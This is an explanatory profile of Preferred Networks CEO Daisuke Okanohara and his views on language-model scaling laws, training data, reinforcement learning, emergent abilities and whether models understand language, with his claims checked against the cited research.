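# Daisuke Okanohara on scaling laws, emergence and the pace of AI progress

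## Who is Daisuke Okanohara, and what did he expect of AI before ChatGPT?

Daisuke Okanohara is a Japanese computer scientist who co-founded Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that makes AI models, computer chips and robots. He has been its chief executive since November 2025. He also writes for specialists and the general public in Japan about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer extracts rules from data. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has publicly discussed why the systems behind such chatbots improve as they grow, whether they understand the text they produce, and how fast they will advance.

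### From search engines to AI chips

As a student at the University of Tokyo, Okanohara won funding three times from Mitou Youth, a state programme for young programmers. His last project there led to the search business of Preferred Infrastructure, the company he started with Toru Nishikawa and others in 2006. He gave this account in *Daisuke Okanohara, Co-founder and President & CEO, Preferred Networks, Inc*, a November 2026 interview with the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun. He received his doctorate in 2010, according to Preferred Networks' executive biographies, *経営者略歴* (2025). He spent his days on research and his nights and mornings on the company, he told Tim Romero, host of the podcast Disrupting Japan, in *This Startup Just Built Japan's Most Powerful Supercomputer* (2018).

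Okanohara and Nishikawa founded Preferred Networks in March 2014 to bring deep learning, the form of machine learning behind most of today's AI, into industry. Okanohara was executive vice president in 2018, chief research officer by 2023 and chief technology officer in July 2025. In November 2025 he took over as chief executive and Nishikawa became chairman, according to their *Co-Founders' Message*.

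The company's products matter for anyone weighing Okanohara's forecasts. He described them in *生成AIの進化と未来* (The evolution and future of generative AI), his April 2026 slides for the research institute of Japan's Ministry of Finance. The company trained a large language model, PLaMo, from scratch in Japan, and the government has begun to use it. It has also been developing a line of AI processors, MN-Core, since 2016. A supercomputer running on them has three times topped the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. The next MN-Core chip, for running language models, is due in 2027. The company also rents out computing power, makes transport robots, and owns a subsidiary, also headed by Okanohara, that markets Matlantis, a program for simulating materials atom by atom.

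In the same slides, he told the ministry's institute that demand for AI computation would keep growing, that supply would be the constraint, and that it was very important for Japan to keep developing its own generative AI. His company sells models and chips, so it benefits if his audience accepts any of these claims. It also has outside investors, including the carmaker Toyota, which invested 1 billion yen in 2015 and another 10.5 billion in 2017, according to a CNBC article carried by NBC San Diego. Okanohara told CNBC that the company would probably aim to go public when it brought its hardware to market, because it would need very large funds then.

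He also sits on the expert panel for the AI Guidelines for Business, the Japanese government's guidance for companies that develop, supply or use AI. He already listed this role in his 2024 talk *未来社会での先端半導体の活用領域* (Where future society will use advanced semiconductors). In his 2023 talk *AIはゲームをどのように変えるのか* (How will AI change games?), he listed his books to date, which were introductions to deep learning from 2021 and 2022, a 2022 book on more specialised topics, and two books from 2023, one for experts and the other, *大規模言語モデルは新たな知能か* (Are large language models a new intelligence?), for general readers. Since 2015 he has also written a monthly column on AI research for the trade magazine Nikkei Robotics.

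### What a language model does

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Okanohara introduced the idea to his Ministry of Finance audience by asking whether "hospital", "play" or "spent" should follow the Japanese for "I, together with my father, ...". He traced the method to Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in a 1948 paper. Shannon generated strings of letters from statistics alone. He got "OCRO HLI RGWR MMIEL" from the frequencies of single letters, and "IN NO IST LAT WHY CRA" from the frequencies of runs of up to three letters. The second string is still nonsense, but it looks more like English.

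Predicting one word at a time is enough to deal with a whole text, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first word, w₂ is the second, and the vertical bar means "given". To write, the model picks a word according to its estimates, adds it to the text and predicts again. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

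Shannon's method of counting fails for longer passages, because most sequences of twenty words have never occurred before. Modern language models replace the table of counts with a neural network, which is a very large formula arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome on. The network takes in words as lists of numbers and outputs a probability for every possible next word. In a commentary printed with Hornstein (2023), *人工知能という分野が謙虚であったことなど一度もない* (AI has never been a modest field), the psycholinguist Naho Orita explained that the network has the advantage of capturing similarity of meaning. It can make sensible predictions in new contexts because it was trained on similar ones.

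The weights start out useless, and training improves them. In next-word prediction, the network predicts the next word of a real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct word. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 2 bits if it was one quarter. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Because the text already contains the correct next word, no human teacher has to write out answers, so developers can train on enormous collections. Orita put the usual amount at the equivalent of hundreds of billions to trillions of Japanese characters. Developers call this first and broadest stage pre-training, and follow it with narrower training, for instance in following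 instructions.

### Two traditions in one laboratory

When Okanohara entered the field, few people expected such a simple exercise to achieve much. In the December 2023 issue of the science journal Kagaku, in a short commentary on Hornstein's essay, he recalled that some twenty years earlier colleagues in his university laboratory were trying to make computers process language with theories drawn from generative grammar. This school of linguistics, associated with Noam Chomsky, describes a language by formal rules and holds that people are born with a faculty for acquiring such rules. A program in this tradition first finds a sentence's subject and verb and works out which phrase sits inside which, then derives a meaning from that structure.

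Machine translation was the most prominent example. Okanohara says the older systems combined elaborate analysis of syntax and meaning, and also had to learn complicated rules of inference. People who preferred to learn from data wanted to use statistics for as much of this as possible. Okanohara now places himself with them on what he calls the "empiricist side" (in translation), but says he had at least some contact with the "nativist side" as a student.

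In a grammar-based system, a linguist labels every part as a noun phrase, verb phrase, subject and so on. Seiya Tokui, a researcher at Preferred Networks, defined deep learning in a Japanese survey article by the lack of such labels. The network contains deep layers of "nameless variables" (in translation). Nobody assigns them a meaning beforehand, and training determines what each one does. Okanohara went from a laboratory where people around him worked on grammar-based systems to a company built on deep learning. His Kagaku commentary, published a year after ChatGPT's release, is largely about how each approach can still be useful to the other.

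### The argument from computing power

In the interview with Gakusei Shinbun, Okanohara said he bet on learning from data so early because of computing power. He recalled that AI had a poor reputation when he was young and that people joked about "artificial unintelligence". But computers, unlike the products of other industries, had improved 1.5-fold a year for decades, and he concluded that AI would one day be part of society's infrastructure.

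AlexNet, a deep learning network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to recognise the objects in photographs. According to Tokui, it beat the runner-up by about 10 percentage points of accuracy. Okanohara said that he and Nishikawa decided to focus entirely on deep learning, and that they separated off the search engine and other existing business to launch Preferred Networks.

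Okanohara is looking back as a successful founder after more than a decade, and the numbers in his story are inconsistent. The published interview says performance would rise "hundreds of millions of times" in 10 or 20 years. Growth of 1.5-fold a year gives about a 58-fold rise in 10 years and a 3,300-fold rise in 20. A hundred-million-fold rise would take about 45 years at that rate. The English text is a translation from Japanese, so the error could as easily be the translator's or the student interviewers' as Okanohara's. The argument still holds in a weaker form, since a 3,300-fold gain would have been enough to change what programs can do, but the passage is too unreliable to treat as a numerical forecast by him.

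The computing power used to build AI has grown as fast as the larger figure requires. In his 2026 slides, Okanohara put that growth at 4.6-fold a year, which produces a hundred-million-fold rise in about 12 years. But this rate covers all the computation that goes into building AI, which developers can raise by buying more chips and running them for longer as well as by using faster ones. If each machine gets 1.5 times better in a year, the remaining factor of three has to come from spending more on additional machines and longer runs. Someone who extrapolated only the steady improvement of hardware would have expected progress in AI, but with much less computation behind it than developers went on to use.

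Evidence from the time supports the outline of his recollection. In November 2012 he published "ニューラルネットの逆襲" (The neural networks strike back) on Preferred Infrastructure's research blog. Preferred Networks began designing its own AI processor in 2016, and in 2018 Romero introduced it as the builder of Japan's most powerful commercial supercomputer. Given these investments, the company evidently expected computing power to matter years before ChatGPT.

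In 2018 he told Romero about another motive. He had interned at Google as a student, and before that, he said, "I did not imagine how AI can be used for solving many problems". There he found that machine learning was essential to search and to image and speech recognition. He also gave a more mundane reason for starting the new company than he did in 2026. Preferred Infrastructure had a growing business selling search and recommendation engines, mostly to media companies, and one firm could not give its full attention both to that and to AI for machines in the physical world. The two accounts are compatible, but the later one makes it look more as if he based the decision on a trend line.

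### What he and his company expected before ChatGPT

Few general forecasts by Okanohara from before November 2022 are openly available. His books of 2021 and 2022 are about technique, and the Nikkei Robotics column is about current research. The 2018 podcast comes closest, though he talked mainly about where AI would run. He expected training to stay in the data centre, because it takes far more computation, and the finished model to run on or near the device, which would send back only the essential information. Most people in the industry then assumed that nearly all computation would move to distant data centres. Okanohara thought this would not work for robots and self-driving cars, which cannot wait for an answer or depend on an internet connection that may drop.

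At the time, one of the company's most prominent projects was developing self-driving cars with Toyota. By 2025 its autonomous driving work was focused on trucks, through a joint venture with the trading house Mitsui. Okanohara told CNBC that ordinary cars would be "extremely difficult" to tackle because the field was so competitive, and that AI for real-world problems takes longer to pay off than purely digital products.

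Preferred Networks discussed machines with general intelligence in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018) (Opinion for the council), dated 7 May 2018, one week before the podcast appeared. The government council was drawing up principles for a "human-centric AI society", and the company complained that people were using the word "AI" for quite different things. Some meant an AI that could solve unfamiliar problems flexibly and creatively. The company wrote that the existence of such an AI was only a hypothesis, with no path to technical feasibility in view at present, and that debates that start from fiction could distract from real risks. Others defined AI so broadly that it included the ordinary software that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters, since it reorders its suggestions according to the user's previous choices. The company expected deep learning and related techniques to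 become one more part of ordinary information technology, as earlier AI techniques had, and to serve as a new method of programming. It suggested that the council speak of a society in which "inductively developed information systems" (in translation) are widespread.

The opinion bears only the company's name. Okanohara was executive vice president at the time and may well have agreed with it, but it is evidence of the firm's position and only indirectly of his. It is also consistent with what he remembers believing, since a technology can become as ordinary and necessary as electricity or water, the comparison he used in 2026, without matching people across most intellectual work.

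## Does he think that making models bigger will keep making them better?

Okanohara only partly agrees that making models bigger will keep making them better. In April 2026, speaking to the Ministry of Finance's institute as head of Preferred Networks, he started from a scaling law, a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as model size, data or computation grows. He said that the gains from pre-training, as developers currently do it, were levelling off at the present scale. He expected progress to continue through better training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes.

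### What the scaling law predicts

The law he cited comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly at OpenAI. The team trained networks ranging in size from 768 parameters, or adjustable weights, to 1.5 billion. The training text, about 16 billion words, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The team varied the amount each network trained on from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then tested the networks on text held back from training and measured the loss, which is the −log p penalty described earlier, averaged over all the tokens.

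For a network with N parameters, D tokens of text and C units of computation, they found:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens. Each formula applies only when nothing else limits the network's performance, and the formula for computation also assumes that developers divide the computation optimally between network size and the amount of text.

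Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Ten times the parameters cuts it by 16%, and ten times the text by 20%. For example, a network with a loss of 3.0 in natural logarithms gives the correct token a typical probability of about 5%. With ten times the computation, the loss falls to 2.67 and the typical probability rises to about 7%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million (2²⁰) times the computation. Kaplan and colleagues did not see the trend weaken at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

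They also gave developers a reason to prefer size. They estimated that with ten times the computation, the best network would be about 5.4 times as large but would train on only 1.9 times as much text. The network's shape hardly mattered. One with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts that Hoffmann and colleagues revised the split between size and text in 2022. The usual rule since then has been to increase both at about the same rate. The 2025 paper adds that researchers still do not know why the loss follows a power law, so anyone who extends the trend to larger models is relying on a pattern without an agreed theory of where it ends.

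Nobody can use these formulas to predict a particular skill. A model whose loss falls by 11% might or might not gain the ability to translate legal Japanese. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak claim, that error falls as a power law of computation, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as it falls. They consider the weak claim testable but argue that the strong one is not, because its supporters do not specify which abilities will appear or when. Okanohara put the two side by side on his slide, writing that prediction accuracy improves predictably the more a model trains and that "various abilities" (in translation) rise as training proceeds. The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues cover only the accuracy.

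### What he said and what his company built

Okanohara's views on scale are easiest to follow from December 2023, because his magazine columns from 2020 to 2022 and his 2023 book on language models are commercial publications. In his Kagaku commentary that month, he wrote that models like ChatGPT had learned to translate, summarise, reason about hypothetical cases and use tools through next-word prediction alone. He said such abilities appear naturally in training above a certain scale, but named no threshold. He agreed that people learn from far less data, and expected researchers to borrow from human development to make AI learn more efficiently. He thought AI would very likely keep improving over the next ten years, but did not say how much of the improvement would come from size.

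His company, Preferred Networks, first built larger models and then smaller ones. In March 2024 it was presenting a model with 13 billion parameters. It then built one with 100 billion under GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry that supports domestic generative AI. Two of its staff explained in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) that, for the programme's next round, the company set out to keep the performance with only 8 billion parameters and cut the cost of running the model to less than a tenth. A small model is cheaper for customers on every request, so the company had a commercial reason to shrink its model whatever its chief researcher thought about scaling laws. But the plan made sense only if the company could make up for the smaller size in some other way.

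By April 2026 Okanohara was saying openly that pre-training was running into a limit. He wrote in a slide heading that improvement through scaling laws was moving into its next era. On the same slide he paraphrased, in Japanese, a December 2024 talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist. In this paraphrase, Sutskever said that there is only one internet, so data will not increase any more, and that data is like fossil fuel.

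### Has pre-training levelled off?

The work of Kaplan and colleagues shows why a shortage of text would matter. They combined size and text in one formula, given here with rounded exponents:

L(N, D) = [(N₀ / N)^0.74 + D₀ / D]^0.1

A larger model shrinks only the first term in the brackets. If the two terms are equal, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only about 7%, because the term for text would remain. They estimate that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty.

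The problem is more urgent because computing power is growing 4.6-fold a year, by Okanohara's figure. If developers used all of that power for pre-training and divided it between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues advised, they would need about 50% more text each year. Under the later rule, which increases model size and data equally, they would need more than twice as much each year, or nearly ten times as much after three years. Okanohara put current training sets at tens of trillions of characters, hundreds of times the size of the 2020 collection.

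Elsewhere in the same talk, he listed exponential growth in training data among the reasons for AI's rapid progress. This seems to conflict with Sutskever's remark, but both can be true if developers have been using a growing share of existing human writing and have now largely run out. Text written by AI, the first remedy he proposed, could also keep the total growing.

His statement that gains are levelling off is harder to check, because he backed it with Sutskever's remark and showed no measurements of loss. Under the original law, 4.6 times the computation should cut the loss by about 7%, as long as the amount of training text grows enough to match. A developer may find that too little for the money even if the law holds exactly. "Levelling off" could mean that the loss is no longer falling as the law predicts, that suitable text has run out, or that the next improvement costs too much.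 Okanohara's use of Sutskever's remark suggests he meant the shortage of text. He also referred to pre-training "as now" done (in translation), which leaves open the possibility that pre-training could improve with different data.

### Better data

Okanohara said that AI now prepares the data used to train AI. Developers start with good sources, use language models to filter out poor text, and add text that models have written. He claimed that better training data can make as much difference as several tens of times more computation. If so, a company with good data could match a rival that uses tens of times as much computation. That would greatly help his own company, since he put the cost of a state-of-the-art model at tens to hundreds of billions of yen.

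As evidence he used a chart from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers collected test results for 77 existing models from 21 families, which are sets of models built by similar methods in different sizes. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The researchers then used principal component analysis, a method for summarizing a large table of results with a few combined scores that capture most of the differences. A single score, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three scores together accounted for about 97%.

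They estimated the computation behind each model with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For Meta's Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Within each family, the general score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation raised the score by about the same amount. The height and slope of the line differed between families, so Ruan and colleagues could ask how much computation the Llama-2 family would need to match a given model from another family. If a model trained with one unit of computation scored as well as a Llama-2 model trained with 30 units, its developers would have used computation 30 times as efficiently.

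Okanohara's figure is a comparison of this kind, but he attributed the whole gap to data quality. Ruan and colleagues described it more neutrally, as a difference in how efficiently model families turn computation into capability. Their families included Phi, trained on synthetic text, and StarCoder, trained mainly on program code. Families also differ in their design, their training methods and their balance of size and text. Isolating the effect of data quality would require training the same network in the same way on two sets of text. Even then, text written to resemble exam questions may raise a model's test scores more than its general usefulness. The chart supports the view that computation is far from the only thing that matters, but not the claim that data alone is worth several tens of times as much computation.

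The straight lines also bear on his claim about levelling off, since they show no flattening within model families up to 2024. But the study is too old to show what happened at the scale developers had reached by 2026. It also measured test scores, which can keep rising as the loss falls by smaller amounts.

Okanohara's company, Preferred Networks, has acted on the idea, with a more modest target. In a project for the 2025 fiscal year, funded through the state technology agency NEDO, it planned to use language models to build what it called one of the world's largest collections of high-quality training data. It wanted models trained on this data to be as accurate as models several times to ten times larger. Training a model ten times as large on the same amount of text takes about ten times the computation, so meeting the target would reduce the computation needed by up to a factor of ten.

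There, too, the engineers relied on more than data. They used the weights of a small model as the starting point for a larger one, which saved computation. They also pruned a model with 31 billion parameters, removing part of its network, and retrained the remaining 8 billion with the larger model as teacher. The company reported that this produced a more accurate model. The pruned model's quality therefore comes partly from a larger model that the company had to train first.

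### Learning from answers that a program can check

The second remedy is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the procedure. It starts with a model that has been through pre-training, which they call the base model. The model writes out a solution to a problem in mathematics or programming. A checking program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code through a set of tests, and returns a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then adjusts the weights so that successful solutions become more probable and failed ones less so. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The goal is to maximise the average reward:

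J(θ) = E[r]

Here θ is the model's weights and E is the average over problems and attempts. If the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds twice, the update makes the word choices that led to those two successes more likely. A common version of the method, PPO, limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of any one choice, which keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model too much. Nobody has to write example solutions or grade attempts by hand, so developers can run the cycle a very large number of times.

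Okanohara told the ministry's institute that this training was rapidly improving models' ability to reason. Citing ProRL, a paper from May 2025, he said that models trained on gradually harder mathematics and programs also get better at a wide range of other problems. He said that performance improves in proportion to the scale of the training. That scale, he said, was similar to that of pre-training, and he expected it to grow further, though he gave no figures or dates.

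### Does this training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Yue and colleagues doubt that such training teaches a model anything fundamentally new. They compared base models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. A standard test with a single attempt would almost certainly miss this ability.

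For mathematics they used models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Even trained versions that had started nearly 30% ahead of their base models eventually fell behind.

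Only the final answer counts, so lucky guesses could have produced this result. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the trained version had each solved 25 of these. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained version for 23. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained versions' solutions. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to give a good solution it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did extend that range.

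Okanohara's argument depends a lot on whether this holds for larger training runs. If reinforcement learning can only bring out what pre-training put in, then a limit on pre-training will eventually limit reinforcement learning too. But Yue and colleagues tested runs that were small by 2026 standards and far smaller than those Okanohara was forecasting. One of their programming models was trained on 12,000 examples for 832 steps. They call for "continual scaling" and for training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns.

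His claim is also slightly different from the one they tested. He said that models improve on problems outside their training set, which could happen even if the base model would have solved them given enough attempts. The more direct reply is *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title adds "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum orders the problems so that each stage prepares the model for the next, much like the gradually harder mathematics Okanohara described.

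The distinction between sharpening and adding also matters less in long tasks. If a proof has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, its chance of completing the proof is about one in a quadrillion. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the chance becomes about 60%. The base model could do every step, but no practical number of attempts would have produced the proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with an astronomical number of tries, which is why they kept to realistic numbers such as 128 and 1,024. By that standard, a model that can now complete the proof has gained an ability. Either way, the trained model is better for ordinary users, because they usually want one good answer and have no program to pick it out of 128.

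### How reinforcement learning scales

Okanohara's statement that performance rises in proportion to the scale of training is too strong if he meant it literally. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solves. With R for that share and C for the computation spent on reinforcement learning, the curve has this form:

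R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model is halfway between them, and B is the steepness of the curve. A model that starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 70% and a steepness of 1, solves 50% of problems at the halfway point. Ten times that computation raises the figure to 66%, and a hundred times raises it only to just under 70%. The researchers tested their models on 1,000 problems of the same kind as those in training, with 16 attempts at each, and found this curve more stable than the power law used for pre-training.

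A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed results almost perfectly, because the S-curve typically flattens only at amounts of computation well beyond what most teams can afford. For mathematics, the curves gave reliable forecasts up to about twice the computation already used, which is a very short range for predicting the next few years. The forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

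The ceiling exists partly because no model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems. Developers can move to harder problems once a model has mastered a set, as in the training Okanohara described. A flat curve on one set is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning as a whole can't improve models further.

Cost is a firmer constraint on his forecast. When reinforcement learning used a small fraction of pre-training's computation, developers could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total cost. Once it matches pre-training, as Okanohara said it does, another tenfold increase would make it cost as much as ten pre-training runs.

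## Does he think language models understand and reason?

Okanohara thinks that language models both understand and reason. In December 2023 he argued that next-word prediction alone could get a model to reason, and in 2026 he credited reinforcement learning with the models' recent rapid gains in reasoning. He was more guarded about understanding in 2023, when he wrote that the models look as if they understand, but in April 2026 he told the Ministry of Finance's institute that training makes them understand.

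His fullest statement on the subject is his Kagaku commentary, a reply to Norbert Hornstein, a generative linguist and emeritus professor at the University of Maryland. Kagaku also printed a reply by Ichigaku Takigawa, a machine-learning researcher at Kyoto University, and a commentary by Naho Orita, who had translated Hornstein's essay. Hornstein enjoyed ChatGPT and expected it to matter as a technology, but he objected to treating it as a theory of how people know their language.

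### Pronouns, impossible grammars and a child's few million sentences

Hornstein began with a test that the linguist Luigi Rizzi had given ChatGPT. "He" cannot refer to John in "He said that John is a nice guy", but it can in "The people that he talks to say that John is a nice guy". Hornstein says that even four-year-olds notice the difference, but ChatGPT ruled out John in both sentences. It seemed to follow a word-order rule that a pronoun can never refer to a name that comes later. People use the sentence's structure instead, and rule out John only when the pronoun is higher than the name in the hierarchy of phrases.

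Okanohara answered that nobody can tell from ChatGPT's responses alone whether it handles such references correctly. He wanted researchers to use the new methods for analysing what happens inside the network. Takigawa added that any response is one sample from a probability distribution and varies with the model, the language and the wording. GPT-4 answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when the question gave the mother and asked for the son. Orita agreed that Rizzi's demonstration proved little.

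If a wrong answer cannot show that a model lacks a rule, Okanohara's side cannot use a fluent answer to show that it has one. Okanohara did offer evidence from inside networks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on strings generated by artificial grammars that nest phrases inside phrases. The models learned the grammars even when some strings broke the rules, and their internal states matched the nested structure. This shows that next-word prediction can produce the kind of grammar Hornstein cares about, though it leaves open how ChatGPT treats English pronouns.

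Hornstein's next objection came from Noam Chomsky. According to generative grammar, the human language faculty excludes certain rules, such as those based on word order alone. A model that can learn these rules as easily as real grammars cannot explain why children learn only the real ones. Okanohara replied that being able to learn a rule is different from learning it. A neural network can represent practically any function, so in principle it could learn any rule. The rule it learns depends on the data and on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

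Takigawa gave an example of why a bias is unavoidable. Most people fill the gap in 2, 4, □, 8 with 6. But the formula n³ − 7n² + 16n − 8 also gives 2, 4 and 8, and puts 4 in the gap. Both rules fit the three known numbers, so those numbers alone can't determine which is right. Hornstein made the same point about language, and asked which biases ChatGPT has. So he and Okanohara agreed on what researchers should investigate. But Okanohara also wrote that the concepts a network acquires depend only on the statistics of the data, which would leave no role for the model's bias, even though he had just said it was important.

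Later evidence favours his distinction. Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small models on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned real English more efficiently. This preference is weaker than the strict exclusion that Hornstein attributes to people. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, still call the models "useless for linguistics", partly because people readily tell real languages from impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that the models are useful to it.

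Okanohara conceded Hornstein's third objection, about the amount of data. A child hears a few million sentences, mostly short and simple, while Hornstein put ChatGPT's training text at 300 billion words. Orita cited the developmental psychologist Michael Frank's estimate that a person takes in about 400 million words in 20 years, or as few as 30 million without reading. By those figures, ChatGPT had 750 to 10,000 times as much. Okanohara wrote that people learn far more efficiently and generalise better, in recognising images and speech as well as in language. He said that ChatGPT and human language ability clearly differ on this point.

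His suggested explanation is that different kinds of learning start automatically at fixed times as a child grows, and that the results of one serve as signals for the next. Brain regions grow and lose connections on a timetable that he called innate. This is a large concession from someone who places himself with the empiricists, but he thinks a schedule for learning is inborn, rather than the constraints on grammar that Hornstein's school proposes.

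Researchers have since tried to train models on amounts of text closer to a child's. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of one competition, whose main tracks allowed at most 100 million words. The winning models beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests, so inefficient training may explain a good part of the gap in data between models and children. But most attempts to order the text from easy to hard did not help. Okanohara's idea is more about the timing of learning mechanisms than the order of sentences, so this result counts against only the simplest version of it.

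### Prediction and explanation

Okanohara agreed with Hornstein that ChatGPT, as it stood, did not explain human language ability, but he thought that finding out why such a simple learning rule works would help explain it in part. He also wrote that because the brain processes language by computation, computers will eventually reproduce human-like language processing, and the algorithm people use will become entirely clear.

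Takigawa doubted this forecast. In a 2024 discussion with Orita in Kagaku, *大規模言語モデルは人間の言語能力の解明に役立つのか？* (Can large language models help explain human language ability?), Takigawa argued that machine learning is meant to produce predictions rather than explanations. Scientists normally test a hypothesis against observations, but developers build a machine-learning model to fit the observations, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model has captured the cause. Takigawa compared treating a language model as a theory of language to treating an aeroplane as an explanation of how birds fly.

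This barely weakens Okanohara's modest claim, since he never said that ChatGPT's success was itself an explanation. It is a serious problem for his forecast, because engineers could build a machine that processes language just as people do and still be unable to say how it works. A trained GPT-4 is already a single formula with an enormous number of terms, and Takigawa also considered the possibility that no shorter one exists for people to understand.

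In his 2023 book on language models, Okanohara speculated that people, too, may learn language by prediction. Orita's doubts about this come from experiments with children. Orita pointed out that a learner needs some knowledge before it can predict anything, which makes the idea circular as an account of how learning begins. Children can predict meaning and sentence structure to some extent, but they have trouble with finer cues such as "an", which may precede "ice cream" but not "ball". Some experiments also found that surprising words are easier to learn, while others found that predictable contexts help more.

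Orita also wanted to know what kind of theory a neural network is supposed to be. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. Orita saw no evidence that artificial networks match the brain's machinery, and no reason to prefer them for describing the problem, since other models can do that and are easier to interpret. In a later discussion with the linguist Yusuke Kubota and the philosopher Shun Tsugita, Orita recalled asking Okanohara and Takigawa about this and being told that they were machine-learning people and it did not matter to them. Orita was paraphrasing two people at once, so this is poor evidence of what Okanohara himself thinks.

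None of this settles whether a model understands what it reads. A system could understand a text by a method quite unlike a person's, and linguists would then learn little about people from studying it. Okanohara's argument that next-word prediction leads to understanding depends on what the models have learned to do.

### Abilities that appear with scale

In the commentary, Okanohara used translation as his main example of the abilities that appear above "a certain scale" (quote translated). ChatGPT learned to translate without special training, from text that he said contained only a tiny amount of translated material.

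In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found that the training text of Google's PaLM model included more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in at least 44 languages, though these were a tiny share of the whole. Leaving out bilingual text made smaller models noticeably worse at translating, but the effect shrank as the models grew. PaLM's developers had not set out to teach it translation, so Okanohara's main point still holds, but the model had seen many more examples of translation than his remark suggests.

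Researchers call a skill an emergent ability if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, even though nobody trained them for it directly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On short arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. If skills really appear this abruptly, nobody can predict them from the performance of smaller models.

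Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose a problem, like the 50-step proof described earlier, counts as solved only if every step is right. With ten steps, and a probability p of getting each one right, a model's chance of solving it is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of ten correct steps |
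|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a multi-step task with all-or-nothing scoring, a model that improves from 50% to 90% accuracy per step has made ordinary progress, but its score rises from almost nothing to more than a third. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct string of digits, and the sudden jump became a gradual rise. They also made jumps appear in image-recognition networks by choosing a stricter score. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual gains.

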